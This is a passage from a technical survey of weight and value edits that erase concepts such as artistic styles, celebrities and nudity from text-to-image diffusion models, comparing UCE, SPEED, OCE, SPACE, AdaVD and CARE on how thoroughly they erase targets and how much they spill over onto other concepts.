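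In a sequence of edits, each edit starts from the current weights, and its retention term penalises only the latest change. If an earlier edit has already shifted a concept, no term in the later edits corrects that shift. A joint edit avoids this problem.

Wu and colleagues analyse how the changes add up. For a target with one token, each edit has the form $\alpha_i\beta_i^\top$, where $\alpha_i$ is the direction in which outputs move and $\beta_i$ determines how strongly each word responds, as $r$ does above. After $N$ edits, the output for a word $x$ has moved by

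$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,(\beta_i\cdot x).$$

The squared length of this sum would grow in proportion to $N$ if the directions $\alpha_i$ were all at right angles to each other, but it can grow in proportion to $N^2$ if they point the same way. Erasures with a common replacement are probably closer to the second case, because every edit moves its target towards the same output, here that of "a person".

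The analysis identifies two sources of interference. First, successive edits can each act on the vector of the shared replacement, which disturbs the replacement and every prompt that overlaps with it. Second, the directions $\alpha_i$ overlap. Wu and colleagues' method, CEASE, adds the replacement to the vectors that must not move. When it detects interference, it also removes from the new edit the main directions in which past edits have moved the outputs. CEASE builds on SPEED's solver, so the gap between the two in the table is a fair estimate of what these additions contribute, which is 11 points of accuracy on the surviving celebrities and the recovery of most of the lost CLIP score.

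## Whether a linear edit can spare every other concept

An edit that changes a key or value matrix from $W$ to $W+\Delta$ changes the output for a text vector $x$ by $\Delta x$. If the edit preserves the outputs for several vectors, it also preserves the output for every weighted sum of them. An edit can therefore change the output for a target $c$ and exactly preserve the outputs for a list of other vectors only if $c$ is not a weighted sum of the vectors on the list. Text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1 have 768 coordinates, so exactly preserving the outputs for 768 independent vectors rules out any edit. The practical questions are how evenly text vectors fill the space and how small the unwanted changes can be when they can't be zero.

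### Two theorems on cross-attention edits

In *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) use two theorems to argue that editing only the cross-attention layers may fail to preserve a wide range of other concepts.

The first theorem limits how far the output $o$ of a cross-attention layer can move. Let the columns of $E$ be the text vectors of a prompt, and let $h$ number the layer's heads, which are parallel attention units with their own key and value matrices. Then

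$$\lVert o'-o\rVert\;\le\;\sum_h\Big(A_h\,\lVert\Delta_{k,h}E\rVert_F+B_h\,\lVert\Delta_{v,h}E\rVert_F\Big).$$

$B_h$ is the most the head's output matrix can stretch a vector, and $A_h$ also depends on the size of the queries and text vectors. The proof separates the effect of the changed values from that of the changed attention weights. No attention weight exceeds one, and the softmax cannot turn a small change in the scores into a large change in the weights.

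The theorem implies that $\Delta E$ must be large for the output to move far on the target, but a developer wants $\Delta E$ to be small on all other prompts.

The second theorem gives the average size of $\Delta E$ over prompts about other concepts. It assumes that their text vectors follow a Gaussian mixture, which means that they form $R$ clusters. Cluster $r$ has probability $\pi_r$, its vectors have means $\mu_r$ (one for each token position), and they scatter around those means with the same variance $\sigma_r^2$ in every direction. For prompts of $m$ tokens,

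$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Delta E\rVert_F^2=C\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2+\sum_{r=1}^{R}\pi_r\lVert\Delta\mu_r\rVert_F^2,\qquad C=m\sum_{r=1}^{R}\pi_r\sigma_r^2 .$$

The factor $m$ appears in the proof but is missing from the theorem. The second term vanishes if the edit doesn't move any cluster's centre, but the first term remains whatever the edit, because vectors that scatter in all directions always have some component that $\Delta$ acts on.

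Lee and colleagues conclude that erasing the target requires a large $\Delta$, which also raises the limit on how much other concepts can change. They address this with a nonlinear gate that applies the change mainly to text about the target.

### What the theorems leave open

The first theorem cannot show that an edit harms other concepts, because it gives only an upper limit. Suppose an edit adds the same vector $u$ to the key of every token in a prompt. $\Delta_kE$ may be very large, but at each image position $p$, every token's score changes by the same amount, $q_p\cdot u/\sqrt d$. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the attention weights don't change. Similarly, a large change to one token's value has little effect wherever that token's attention weight is small.

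The second theorem gives an exact average, but it depends on the assumption of equal variances. If cluster $r$ instead has a covariance matrix $\Sigma_r$, the same for every token, the first term becomes

$$m\sum_{r=1}^{R}\pi_r\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta\Sigma_r\Delta^\top\big),$$

which can be small even when $\Delta$ is large. The edit only has to act along directions in which other concepts hardly vary.

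A two-dimensional example shows how much the choice of edit affects other concepts. Suppose the vectors of other concepts are centred on zero, with variance 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, and the target is $c=(0.8,\,0.6)$. An edit of the form $\Delta=W(a-c)\,r^\top$ moves the target's output to that of its replacement $a$ if $r\cdot c=1$, and it moves the output of any other vector $x$ by $r\cdot x$ times as much. With $r=(0.8,\,0.6)$, the average of $(r\cdot x)^2$ is $0.64\times1+0.36\times0.01=0.64$. With $r=(0,\,1.67)$, which ignores the first axis, the average is $2.78\times0.01=0.03$. The second edit disturbs other concepts far less, even though its squared size, $\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2$, is almost three times that of the first.

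The least-squares edits already use directions in which the retained vectors are small. UCE's direction $r=M^{-1}c$, for example, gives little weight to directions in which those vectors are large.

Even with equal variances, the unavoidable change may be small. If other vectors have a length of about 1 and scatter evenly around zero in 768 dimensions, the variance in each direction is 1/768. An edit with $r=c$, where $c$ also has length 1, then typically moves another vector only $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 4%, as far as the target. An average over all concepts is also a poor guide to the effect on close neighbours. A vector whose inner product with the target is 0.8 would move 80% as far, but a handful of such neighbours would barely affect the average.

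Lee and colleagues showed that cross-attention edits can seriously damage other concepts. They erased 100 artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of several methods, then tested the edited models on 100 other styles and 100 celebrities.

| Method | CLIP score, erased styles | CLIP score, other styles | Celebrities recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 29.6 | 29.0 | 90.9 |
| ESD-x | 20.9 | 21.2 | 81.4 |
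| UCE | 21.3 | 25.7 | 3.7 |
| MACE | 22.6 | 28.6 | 10.8 |

ESD-x suppressed the other styles about as much as the targets but left most celebrities recognisable, whereas MACE preserved the other styles but not the celebrities. A limit that depends only on the size of the edit would not predict this difference. The concepts each method protects during the edit probably explain more of it.

### SPEED: editing only in unused directions

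*SPEED* gives a proof that UCE's error on the retained set can never be zero. This result is slightly too strong, because editing a target orthogonal to every retained vector would not affect any of them. Such a target is unlikely, though, because text vectors share a common component.

SPEED, the method, rules out changes to retained concepts instead of penalising them. Let the columns of $C_{\text{ret}}$ be the retained vectors, with one vector per concept. SPEED decomposes the matrix $C_{\text{ret}}C_{\text{ret}}^\top$ into directions $u_i$ at right angles to each other, each with a singular value

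$$s_i=\sum_j (u_i\cdot p_j)^2 ,$$

where $p_j$ is the $j$-th retained vector. If $s_i=0$, no retained vector has any component along $u_i$, and the edit is free to use that direction. Let $N$ be the matrix that projects a vector onto the free directions. SPEED restricts the edit to the form $\Delta N$ and minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta N)C_{\text{target}}-WC_{\text{repl}}\rVert_F^2+\lVert\Delta N\rVert_F^2 .$$

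It needs no retention term, because $\Delta N$ has no effect on any retained vector. With a single target and a weight of $\lambda$ on the ridge term (SPEED uses 1), the solution moves a vector $x$ by the share

$$\frac{c^\top N x}{\lambda+c^\top N c}$$

of the full distance $W(a-c)$. This is TIME's formula applied only to the parts of $c$ and $x$ that lie outside the retained span.

The two-dimensional example in which UCE harmed one neighbour while protecting another gives a similar result here. The target is $c=(1,0)$, the retained neighbour is $x=(0.8,\,0.6)$, the unlisted neighbour is $y=(0.8,\,-0.6)$, and $\lambda=0.1$.

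| Vector | UCE | Null-space edit |
|---|---|---|
| Target $c$ | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Retained neighbour $x$ | 0.14 | 0 |
| Unlisted neighbour $y$ | 1.15 | 1.25 |

The null-space edit protects $x$ completely but moves $y$ even further than UCE does. The edit can act only along the one remaining free direction, $(0.6,\,-0.8)$, and $y$ has a larger component in that direction than the target does. In 768 dimensions the effect would usually be much weaker, but the constraint still does not guarantee protection for concepts that are not on the list.

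### When the retained set fills the space

The number of free directions is 768 minus the number of linearly independent retained vectors. *SPEED* starts from a list of 1,734 artistic styles when it erases a style, and from a list of 1,352 fictional characters, taken from popular Wikipedia pages, when it erases a character. Either list is long enough to span all 768 dimensions and leave no free direction for the edit.

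SPEED therefore also treats a direction as free if its singular value is small but nonzero. The cut-off is 0.1 for erasing a few concepts and 0.0001 for erasing many celebrities together. Since $s_i$ is the sum of the retained vectors' squared components along $u_i$, a cut-off of 0.1 admits directions along which all the retained vectors have only small components.

The formula for one target shows how much error this allows. If every admitted direction has a singular value below $\tau$, the squared shares of all the retained vectors add up to at most

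$$\frac{\tau\,\lVert Nc\rVert^2}{(1+\lVert Nc\rVert^2)^2}\;\le\;\frac{\tau}{4}.$$

With $\tau=0.1$, no retained vector can move by more than 16% of $W(a-c)$. With $\tau=0.0001$, the limit is 0.5%. The stricter cut-off is practical for celebrities because the retained list has only 100 names, which span at most 100 of the 768 dimensions.

SPEED also shortens the list of retained concepts. It computes an edit without any protection, measures how far each retained concept would move, and keeps only those that would move more than average. For a single target, these are the concepts with the largest squared inner products with the target. SPEED then adds copies of the remaining vectors, shifted slightly along the direction that changes the output of $W$ least, and filters those copies too. Finally, it requires the outputs for the start token and the empty prompt to stay exactly the same, since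 every image depends on them.

These additions matter more than the null-space constraint. The table shows the results when *SPEED* erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The FID compares images in the styles of Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio before and after the edit.

| Edit | CLIP score, Van Gogh | Average FID, four other styles |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 28.75 | – |
| UCE | 28.10 | 44.5 |
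| Null-space constraint only | 27.20 | 50.4 |
| With start token and empty prompt fixed | 27.20 | 48.2 |
| With the list filtered as well | 26.68 | 38.0 |
| With altered copies added (full SPEED) | 26.29 | 29.4 |

The plain null-space edit disturbed the other styles more than UCE did, although it also erased Van Gogh more thoroughly. Filtering the list improved both erasure and preservation, because a shorter list leaves more directions that the edit can use without affecting the concepts most at risk. But when the researchers raised the filter's threshold further, the other styles changed more again, because too few concepts remained on the list to represent them.

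The full SPEED method still changed the other styles, and it did not beat UCE in every case. After Picasso was erased, for example, the FID for Monet was 19.9 with SPEED and 16.7 with UCE. SPEED's advantage grew with the number of targets. When Snoopy was the only target, the FID for Hello Kitty was 21.7 with SPEED and 27.9 with UCE. When Mickey and SpongeBob were also targets, it was 26.2 with SPEED and 38.2 with UCE. Thirty people viewed samples of SPEED's images and judged the erased character to be gone in 98% of cases, so the good preservation did not come from a failure to erase.

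The difference was largest for celebrities. The unedited model produced recognisable images of the 100 retained celebrities 89.7% of the time. After SPEED had erased 100 others, the figure was 85.5%, compared with 80.2% for MACE and 20.9% for UCE. A face-recognition program still identified the erased celebrities in 5.9% of SPEED's images. Editing the model took five seconds with SPEED and about half an hour with MACE.

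However, the 100 celebrities in this test were the ones on SPEED's retained list, so the result shows that SPEED preserves listed concepts, not that it spares unlisted ones. Ordinary COCO captions, which were not on the list, are better evidence about unlisted concepts. Their average CLIP score fell only from 26.53 to 26.22 with SPEED, but to 13.49 with UCE. But as earlier tests showed, such captions rarely reveal damage to close neighbours of the erased concepts.

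### Rotating the keys

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, question editing the matrix $W$ by adding a change to it. Addition alters the lengths and directions of the columns of $W$ and the angles between them. They propose multiplying $W$ by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection), which preserves the columns' lengths and the angles between them. Their method, Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE), applies this only to the key matrices.

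They motivate the idea with three changes to the key and value matrices of a model drawing a cat:

- Halving all the weights had a negligible effect on the cat.
- Rotating each column separately badly degraded the image.
- Applying one small rotation to the whole matrix kept the image quality but clearly changed what the image showed.

Sun and colleagues conclude from this that the directions of the columns carry a concept's meaning and that the angles between them maintain image quality. Their evidence is example images for a single concept. The third change preserved all the angles but still changed the cat, so preserving the angles does not preserve every concept. The queries don't rotate with the keys, so a rotated key no longer fits the queries it used to fit. A rotation can spare another concept only if it leaves that concept's key roughly where it was, which a rotation doesn't guarantee.

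The simplest version of the method therefore has an erasure term and a retention term, much like UCE:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\;\lVert QWC_{\text{target}}-WC_{\text{repl}}\rVert_F^2+\lVert QWC_{\text{ret}}-WC_{\text{ret}}\rVert_F^2 .$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which asks for the rotation that best aligns one set of vectors with another. Put the vectors to be rotated side by side in $A=[WC_{\text{target}},\,WC_{\text{ret}}]$ and their destinations in $B=[WC_{\text{repl}},\,WC_{\text{ret}}]$. Because $Q$ preserves lengths, $\lVert QA\rVert_F$ is the same for every $Q$, and

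$$\lVert QA-B\rVert_F^2=\lVert A\rVert_F^2+\lVert B\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top BA^\top).$$

Only the last term depends on $Q$. If the singular value decomposition of $BA^\top$ is $USV^\top$, the best choice is $Q=UV^\top$.

A rotation faces a restriction that an added matrix does not. Suppose it must erase $c$ exactly, so that $QWc=Wa$, and retain $x$ exactly, so that $QWx=Wx$. Since $Q$ preserves lengths and inner products,

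$$\lVert Wa\rVert=\lVert QWc\rVert=\lVert Wc\rVert,\qquad (Wa)\cdot(Wx)=(QWc)\cdot(QWx)=(Wc)\cdot(Wx).$$

A $Q$ that meets both requirements exists if and only if the keys of the target and the replacement have the same length and the same inner product with the key of $x$.

Real concepts will rarely meet these conditions. To turn "cat" into "dog" without affecting "tiger", the key for "dog" would have to be exactly as close to the key for "tiger" as the key for "cat" is. Each further retained concept adds another such condition. The Procrustes solution is therefore usually a compromise that neither fully erases the target nor leaves every retained concept unchanged. An added matrix can turn the target into any replacement without changing the retained concepts, as long as the target's vector is not a weighted sum of theirs.

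The final version of OCE drops the demand that each target should match its replacement. It collects the keys of all the targets and finds the subspace they span, with projection matrix $R$. It does the same for the replacements, with projection matrix $R_*$. It then obtains $Q$ as before, but from the singular value decomposition of

$$-\lambda_e(I-R_*)R+W\big(\lambda_0K_0+\lambda_r C_nC_n^\top\big)W^\top .$$

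The first term turns the targets away from whatever they don't share with the replacements. $K_0$ is the average of $ee^\top$ over the token vectors $e$ in COCO captions, and $C_n$ holds the specific concepts to retain. The weights $\lambda_e$, $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_r$ set the balance. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a target may end up between concepts instead of at the intended replacement.

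They tested the method on 100 erased and 100 retained celebrities, with these recognition rates:

| Method | Erased celebrities (%) | Retained celebrities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| UCE | 58.7 | 76.8 |
| MACE | 8.0 | 91.6 |
| SPEED | 5.2 | 92.7 |
| OCE, matching each target to its replacement | 7.6 | 91.4 |
| OCE, final version | 3.4 | 94.4 |

These figures can be compared only with each other. UCE left 59% of the erased celebrities recognisable here but none in *SPEED*'s version of the test, so the two set-ups must differ in some important way.

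Most of OCE's lead comes from the switch to subspaces. Rotating instead of adding does not explain it, since the simple rotation did slightly worse than SPEED on both measures. The retained celebrities were again on the list that the method protects.

In tests on ten everyday classes (such as cat, dog and truck), SPEED, UCE and OCE all kept accuracy on the other nine classes at around 98%, so the tests barely distinguish the methods on spillover. OCE erased the target more thoroughly, with CLIP still recognising it in about 3% of images on average, compared with about 13% after SPEED or UCE.

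The trade-off between erasure and preservation also remained. When Sun and colleagues raised the erasure weight $\lambda_e$ from 900 to 1,200 in the test with 100 celebrities, recognition fell from 3.4% to 2.0% for the targets and from 94.4% to 89.7% for the retained celebrities.

### Sparse matrices

*Empty SPACE* addresses a different weakness, UCE's incomplete erasure in SDXL. SPEED erased even less in that model, and CLIP still recognised Van Gogh's style in 92% of images after the SPEED edit. On 142 risky prompts, the unedited model produced 61 images with nudity, compared with 51 after SPEED and 37 after UCE.

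The penalty that SPACE adds to UCE's objective $L(W')$ depends on the absolute size of every entry in the new matrix:

$$\min_{W'}\;L(W')+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|W'_{ij}| .$$

This problem has no one-step solution, so SPACE repeats two operations up to 1,000 times. It takes a small step that reduces $L$, then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, setting any that would cross zero to zero. This takes less than two minutes on SDXL. The penalty applies to the weights themselves, not to the change in them, so 80 to 90% of the key and value weights become zero, whether or not they relate to the target.

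SPACE reduced the number of images with nudity to 16. It used a more specific target and replacement than UCE, and UCE did worse when given the same ones. Two tests with Van Gogh's style suggest that sparsity is responsible for the stronger erasure. Without the sparsity penalty, the same procedure produced images much like UCE's. Increasing the weight on UCE's erasure term damaged the images in general before it removed the style.

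It is less clear that SDXL's size makes the dense edits fail, as *Empty SPACE* proposes. In the closed-form solution, each row of the new matrix solves its own least-squares problem, so adding rows does not weaken the edit. Tiny changes to many weights can add up to the full change in the output. One dense edit, RECE, also worked in SDXL, erasing Van Gogh's style almost as thoroughly as SPACE did when Van Gogh and Monet were both targets. The paper reports that erasing objects and celebrities from large models often doesn't require sparsity, which would be surprising if the number of weights were the obstacle. The paper suggests that styles and nudity are harder to erase because they depend on many features across the whole image.

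The effects on other styles are large and irregular. The table shows how often, in percent, CLIP recognised each style in SDXL's images after SPACE had erased one, two or three of the styles.

| Styles erased | Van Gogh | Monet | Picasso | Warhol | Hokusai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Van Gogh | 72 | 88 | 58 | 74 | 100 |
| Van Gogh, Monet | 68 | 74 | 92 | 88 | 100 |
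| Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso | 54 | 54 | 30 | 80 | 100 |

Erasing only Van Gogh's style degraded Picasso's more than Van Gogh's own. When Monet was added as a second target, Picasso's recovered to 92%. Nothing in the objective explains why erasing a second style should help an unrelated one, so the damage may depend on exactly which weights reach zero.

Another experiment in *Empty SPACE* suggests how this damage arises. The researchers erased Van Gogh's style while retaining Monet's and Dalí's, and examined the model at different points in the procedure. Most of the weights that ended at zero got there early, and the model then drew the two retained styles poorly. Further iterations restored those styles by adjusting the remaining weights. For a style not on the retained list, only the ridge term contributes to such a repair, and it applies equally to all directions.

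A stronger penalty also affects unrelated images more. In Juggernaut-XL, a model based on SDXL, raising $\lambda$ from 0.025 to 0.04 reduced the number of images with nudity from 48 to 19. The same change raised the Kernel Inception Distance, a measure similar to FID, from 0.004 to 0.011 on prompts unrelated to nudity.

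## The different effects of changing keys and changing values

A key determines how much weight an image position gives to a token, and a value determines what the token contributes there. UCE, RECE and MACE edit both the key and value matrices, while SPEED edits only the value matrices and OCE only the key matrices. Either kind of edit can remove a concept, but the two kinds affect the rest of the prompt differently.

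### How a key edit affects the other words

Suppose a prompt has only three tokens, the start token, "cat" and "sofa", and their attention weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 at an image position where a cat is forming. Suppose also that each value consists of two numbers, the first for cat features and the second for sofa features. If "cat" has the value (10, 0), "sofa" has (0, 10) and the start token has (0, 0), the layer's output is (4, 1).

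We can compare two edits. The first changes the key of "cat" so that the exponential of its score falls to a quarter of its old size. The second leaves the key alone and changes the value of "cat" to (0, 0).

| | Start token | "cat" | "sofa" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | (4, 1) |
| Key of "cat" changed | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 | (1.4, 1.4) |
| Value of "cat" changed | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | (0, 1) |

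The key edit raised the weight of "sofa" by 43%, although the key and value of "sofa" stayed the same. The softmax makes the weights add up to one, so any weight "cat" loses goes to the other tokens. The value edit removed the cat features and left the sofa's contribution unchanged.

In general, if a key edit multiplies the exponential of token $j$'s score by $f$, the new weights are

$$a_j'=\frac{f\,a_j}{1-a_j+f\,a_j},\qquad a_i'=\frac{a_i}{1-a_j+f\,a_j}\quad(i\ne j).$$

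All the other weights grow or shrink by the same factor, which is large only where the edited token had a lot of weight. If "cat" had started with 5% of the weight, the same edit would have raised the other weights by only 4%. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the start token would gain most of the weight a word loses, because it already has most of the total.

The size of $f$ depends on the query, because $f=\exp(q\cdot\Delta k/\sqrt d)$, where $\Delta k$ is the change in the key. One key edit can therefore have different effects at different positions and denoising steps, and can even raise a token's weight in one place and lower it in another. A change $\Delta v$ in the value always moves the output by $a_j\,\Delta v$. The direction is the same everywhere, and only the attention weight affects the distance. (Later layers may still attend differently after a value edit, because they compute their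 queries from the changed image features.)

This difference matters for spillover because all concepts share the same matrices. Suppose an edit aimed at "cat" also shifts "tiger" slightly. In the prompt "a tiger on a rock", a shifted value changes what "tiger" contributes, while a shifted key changes the attention weights of both "tiger" and "rock". Similarly, when MACE's refinement edits the keys of the words around the target, it also changes the weight of the target's own token.

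### Editing values alone

*SPEED* provides the most direct comparison. It applied its null-space edit to the keys, the values or both when erasing Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table uses the same four neighbouring styles as SPEED's other Van Gogh tests.

| Matrices edited | CLIP score, Van Gogh | Average FID, four other styles | FID, COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.75 | – | – |
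| Keys | 27.67 | 37.2 | 18.7 |
| Values | 26.29 | 29.4 | 20.4 |
| Both | 26.24 | 42.0 | 23.2 |

Editing only the keys erased less than editing only the values, but changed all four neighbouring styles more. Editing both hardly improved the erasure compared with editing only the values, and it raised the average FID for the other styles by almost 13 points. On ordinary captions, editing only the keys changed the images slightly less than editing only the values did.

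When both methods edited keys and values in the same test, SPEED's average FID for the four styles was 42.0, close to UCE's 44.5. Much of SPEED's advantage over UCE in preserving other styles after this erasure therefore seems to come from leaving the keys unchanged, although SPEED also erased Van Gogh's style more thoroughly.

The ablation covers only one target, a style, and value edits may work better for styles because style is mostly a matter of appearance. A key edit can also raise FID by rearranging a picture, even if the style is unchanged. Classification accuracy for the neighbouring styles would help separate changes in layout from loss of style.

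Key edits can erase some concepts. OCE, for example, did slightly better than SPEED at both erasing and preserving celebrities. If an edit moves enough attention away from a name, little of the name's value reaches the image. The weak erasure in SPEED's ablation may therefore be specific to styles or to the kind of edit used there.

### AdaVD removes the target's direction from each value

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, edit the values while the model is running and leave the weights alone. Their method, AdaVD, first computes the target's value vector $t$ in each cross-attention layer. For a name with several tokens it uses only the last one, such as "Gogh", whose vector also contains information from the tokens before it. Then, at every denoising step, it subtracts from each token's value $v$ the component along $t$:

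$$v'=v-\frac{t\cdot v}{t\cdot t}\,t .$$

The method skips the start token. With several targets, it removes the components along all of their directions together.

The subtraction also removes features that the target shares with its neighbours. Suppose a value has three coordinates: one for features that all cartoon characters share, one for Snoopy's own features and one for Mickey's. Snoopy's value is $t=(1,1,0)$ and Mickey's is $v=(1,0,1)$. Their inner product is 1 and $t\cdot t$ is 2, so the method subtracts half of $t$ from Mickey's value and leaves $(0.5,\,-0.5,\,1)$. Mickey's value loses half of its shared cartoon component and gains a negative Snoopy component.

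Wang and colleagues found that plain projection sometimes removed too much from other concepts. They therefore multiply the subtracted component by a gate that depends on the cosine similarity between the two values:

$$\delta(t,v)=\frac{s}{1+\exp\!\big(-p\,(\cos(t,v)-\epsilon)\big)} .$$

For objects, styles and celebrities, AdaVD uses $s=2$, $p=100$ and $\epsilon=0.93$, which makes the gate $\delta$ almost a switch. The paper reports a cosine similarity of 0.65 between "Mickey" and "Snoopy", where $\delta$ is about $10^{-12}$ and the token is left almost unchanged. At a similarity of 0.93 the gate is exactly 1, and for a perfect match it is almost 2. AdaVD then subtracts the target's component almost twice, so a value equal to $t$ becomes almost $-t$ instead of zero. Like ESD with a positive strength, AdaVD with these settings pushes past a blank and away from the target.

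Lowering $\epsilon$ to 0.6 would open the gate almost fully for Mickey too. In example images, lower thresholds erased Snoopy more strongly but also changed Mickey more.

AdaVD's gate keeps the damage to other concepts small. After AdaVD erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Snoopy's CLIP score fell from 28.5 to 20.3, and the FID for Mickey was 5.7, compared with 33.1 for SPM and 118.0 for MACE. *SPEED* reports a Mickey FID of 23.4 for its own edit in a similar test with fewer sampling steps. SPM scored 31.2 there, close to its score in AdaVD's test, so the two tests seem roughly comparable. Both AdaVD and SPEED edit only values, so AdaVD's lead can't come from choosing values over keys. A more likely reason is the gate, which can switch AdaVD off for a particular token, while a weight edit applies to every prompt.

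The same gate can also fail to suppress the target. AdaVD did not remove Van Gogh's style from a prompt that described "The Starry Night" as a masterpiece in that style. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the words "Starry Night", which the model associates closely with the painter. Doubling $s$ or adding "Starry Night" as a second target solved the problem, but adding the second target could also affect pictures of ordinary starry nights.

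They also wanted the strength of the edit to vary between tokens because, in example images, setting the words' values to zero changed the picture more than doing the same to the closing tokens' values. But Yi and colleagues had found the closing tokens more influential. The results may not conflict, because AdaVD's comparison counts the start token among the words, so setting the words' values to zero also removed the value that usually receives most of the attention.

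In a test with up to 40 targets, images of other concepts stayed close to the originals, but small changes accumulated, for example in Pooh Bear's hands and mouth. Generating an image takes 1.8 seconds with AdaVD, compared with 0.9 seconds for a model edited by MACE.

AdaVD also erased Snoopy from example images generated by Stable Diffusion 3. For that model's T5 encoder, it averages the vectors of the target's words instead of using the last word's vector. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends value edits to multimodal attention, in which text and image tokens attend to one another.

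### CARE protects features that retained concepts use

Upman et al. keep AdaVD's gate but change the direction that the method removes. Their method, CARE (Covariance-Aware Retained-subspace Erasure), records the values $b_1,\dots,b_M$ of a few retained concepts in each layer and computes

$$d=\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} b_mb_m^\top+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t,\qquad v'=v-\delta(t,v)\,\frac{d\cdot v}{d\cdot d}\,d .$$

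The matrix in brackets is large in directions where the retained values have large components, so its inverse shrinks the components of $t$ in those directions. Upman et al. call it a covariance matrix, but they don't subtract the mean of the values first, so the matrix also protects whatever the retained concepts have in common.

In the earlier Snoopy and Mickey example, let the only retained value be the shared cartoon feature, $(1,0,0)$. With $\gamma=0.2$, the matrix is diagonal with entries 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and $d$ points along $(1,6,0)$. The table shows the values after each edit with the gate set to 1.

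| | Snoopy | Mickey |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Removing $t$ | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 1) |
| Removing $d$ | (0.81, −0.14, 0) | (0.97, −0.16, 1) |

Mickey keeps nearly all of the shared features. Snoopy keeps most of them too, but loses the features that distinguish him from other characters.

The parameter $\gamma$ controls how strongly the edit protects the retained values. When $\gamma$ is very large, $d$ points along $t$ and CARE becomes AdaVD. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $d$ approaches the part of $t$ at right angles to all the retained values, and the edit leaves those values unchanged. This is the same idea as SPEED's null space, applied to values instead of text vectors.

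CARE's direction resembles UCE's $r=M^{-1}c$, but $d$ also determines where the output moves, so CARE has no replacement concept.

The next table compares the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Lower is better for both measures. The averages cover five other concepts when the target is Snoopy and four for the remaining targets.

| Target | CLIP score, unedited | CLIP score, AdaVD | CLIP score, CARE | Average FID, AdaVD | Average FID, CARE |
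|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 28.5 | 20.3 | 19.4 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Van Gogh | 29.2 | 24.9 | 23.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Picasso | 29.1 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Monet | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Bruce Lee | 30.8 | 20.7 | 18.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Marilyn Monroe | 27.7 | 19.9 | 17.7 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Melania Trump | 29.8 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

CARE did at least as well as AdaVD on every average. The largest improvement was for Tom Cruise when Bruce Lee was erased, with an FID of 5.9 for CARE and 13.1 for AdaVD. Two concepts changed slightly more with CARE: Andy Warhol's style when Van Gogh was erased, and Anne Hathaway when Melania Trump was erased.

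With several targets, CARE protected other concepts partly by erasing the targets less. When the targets were Snoopy and Mickey, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6 with CARE and 19.9 with AdaVD.

Upman et al. took AdaVD's figures for these tests from its original paper, so small differences could come from the set-up. They also ran both methods under the same conditions in a smaller test of $\gamma$, and the results again favoured CARE. With Bruce Lee as the target, the FID for Tom Cruise was 11.7 with AdaVD and 6.5 with CARE.

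The CLIP scores for cartoon characters are harder to reconcile with good preservation. After CARE erased Snoopy, SpongeBob's score was 22.7, compared with 27.3 for both the unedited model and AdaVD. Mickey's score also fell, from 26.5 to 23.9. The low FIDs suggest that the images hardly changed, so they should match their prompts about as well as before. When CARE erased both Snoopy and Mickey, SpongeBob's score was 27.2, almost the same as in the unedited model. Upman et al. don't discuss the discrepancy. Until someone explains it, the results for styles and celebrities are better evidence for CARE than those for cartoon characters.

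CARE's gate still depends on the similarity between $v$ and the original $t$, so the new direction affects only tokens that pass the gate. With AdaVD's settings, neither method would edit a token as different from Snoopy as "Mickey". The changes in images of Mickey must come from other tokens, or from layers where the similarity is higher.

### Choosing the retained concepts for CARE

The default set contains six retained concepts, separate from the target's identity. Upman et al. tested other sets by erasing Bruce Lee and checking images of Tom Cruise. Concepts closely related to the target gave the worst results, raising Bruce Lee's CLIP score from 17.2 to 22.9, which means weaker erasure, and the FID for Tom Cruise from 6.5 to 10.0. Random concepts weakened both erasure and preservation, while unrelated ones mainly harmed preservation.

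According to the paper, erasure is weaker because closely related concepts share features that make the target recognisable, so CARE protects those features too. This doesn't explain why Tom Cruise's images also changed more. One possible reason is that the edit removes a value's entire component along $d$, however little of $t$ remains in $d$. If the retained concepts cover most of what is specific to Bruce Lee, $d$ may point towards leftover features that other people's values also contain.

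Reducing $\gamma$ too far, to 0.10, instead left Bruce Lee barely erased, with a CLIP score of 30.0, though the FID for Tom Cruise was only 4.4. At 0.20, Bruce Lee's score was 17.2. The formula changes smoothly with $\gamma$, so this sudden change suggests that the image model needs only a modest amount of identity information to draw a recognisable face.

The number of retained concepts mattered less than their type. With four to ten retained concepts, Bruce Lee's CLIP score stayed between 16.4 and 17.3, and Tom Cruise's FID stayed between 5.7 and 6.5. Two were enough for an FID of 6.1. However, these tests cover only one target and one other celebrity, and a handful of retained faces may not represent everyone who resembles the target.

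### Concepts inside the value and output matrices

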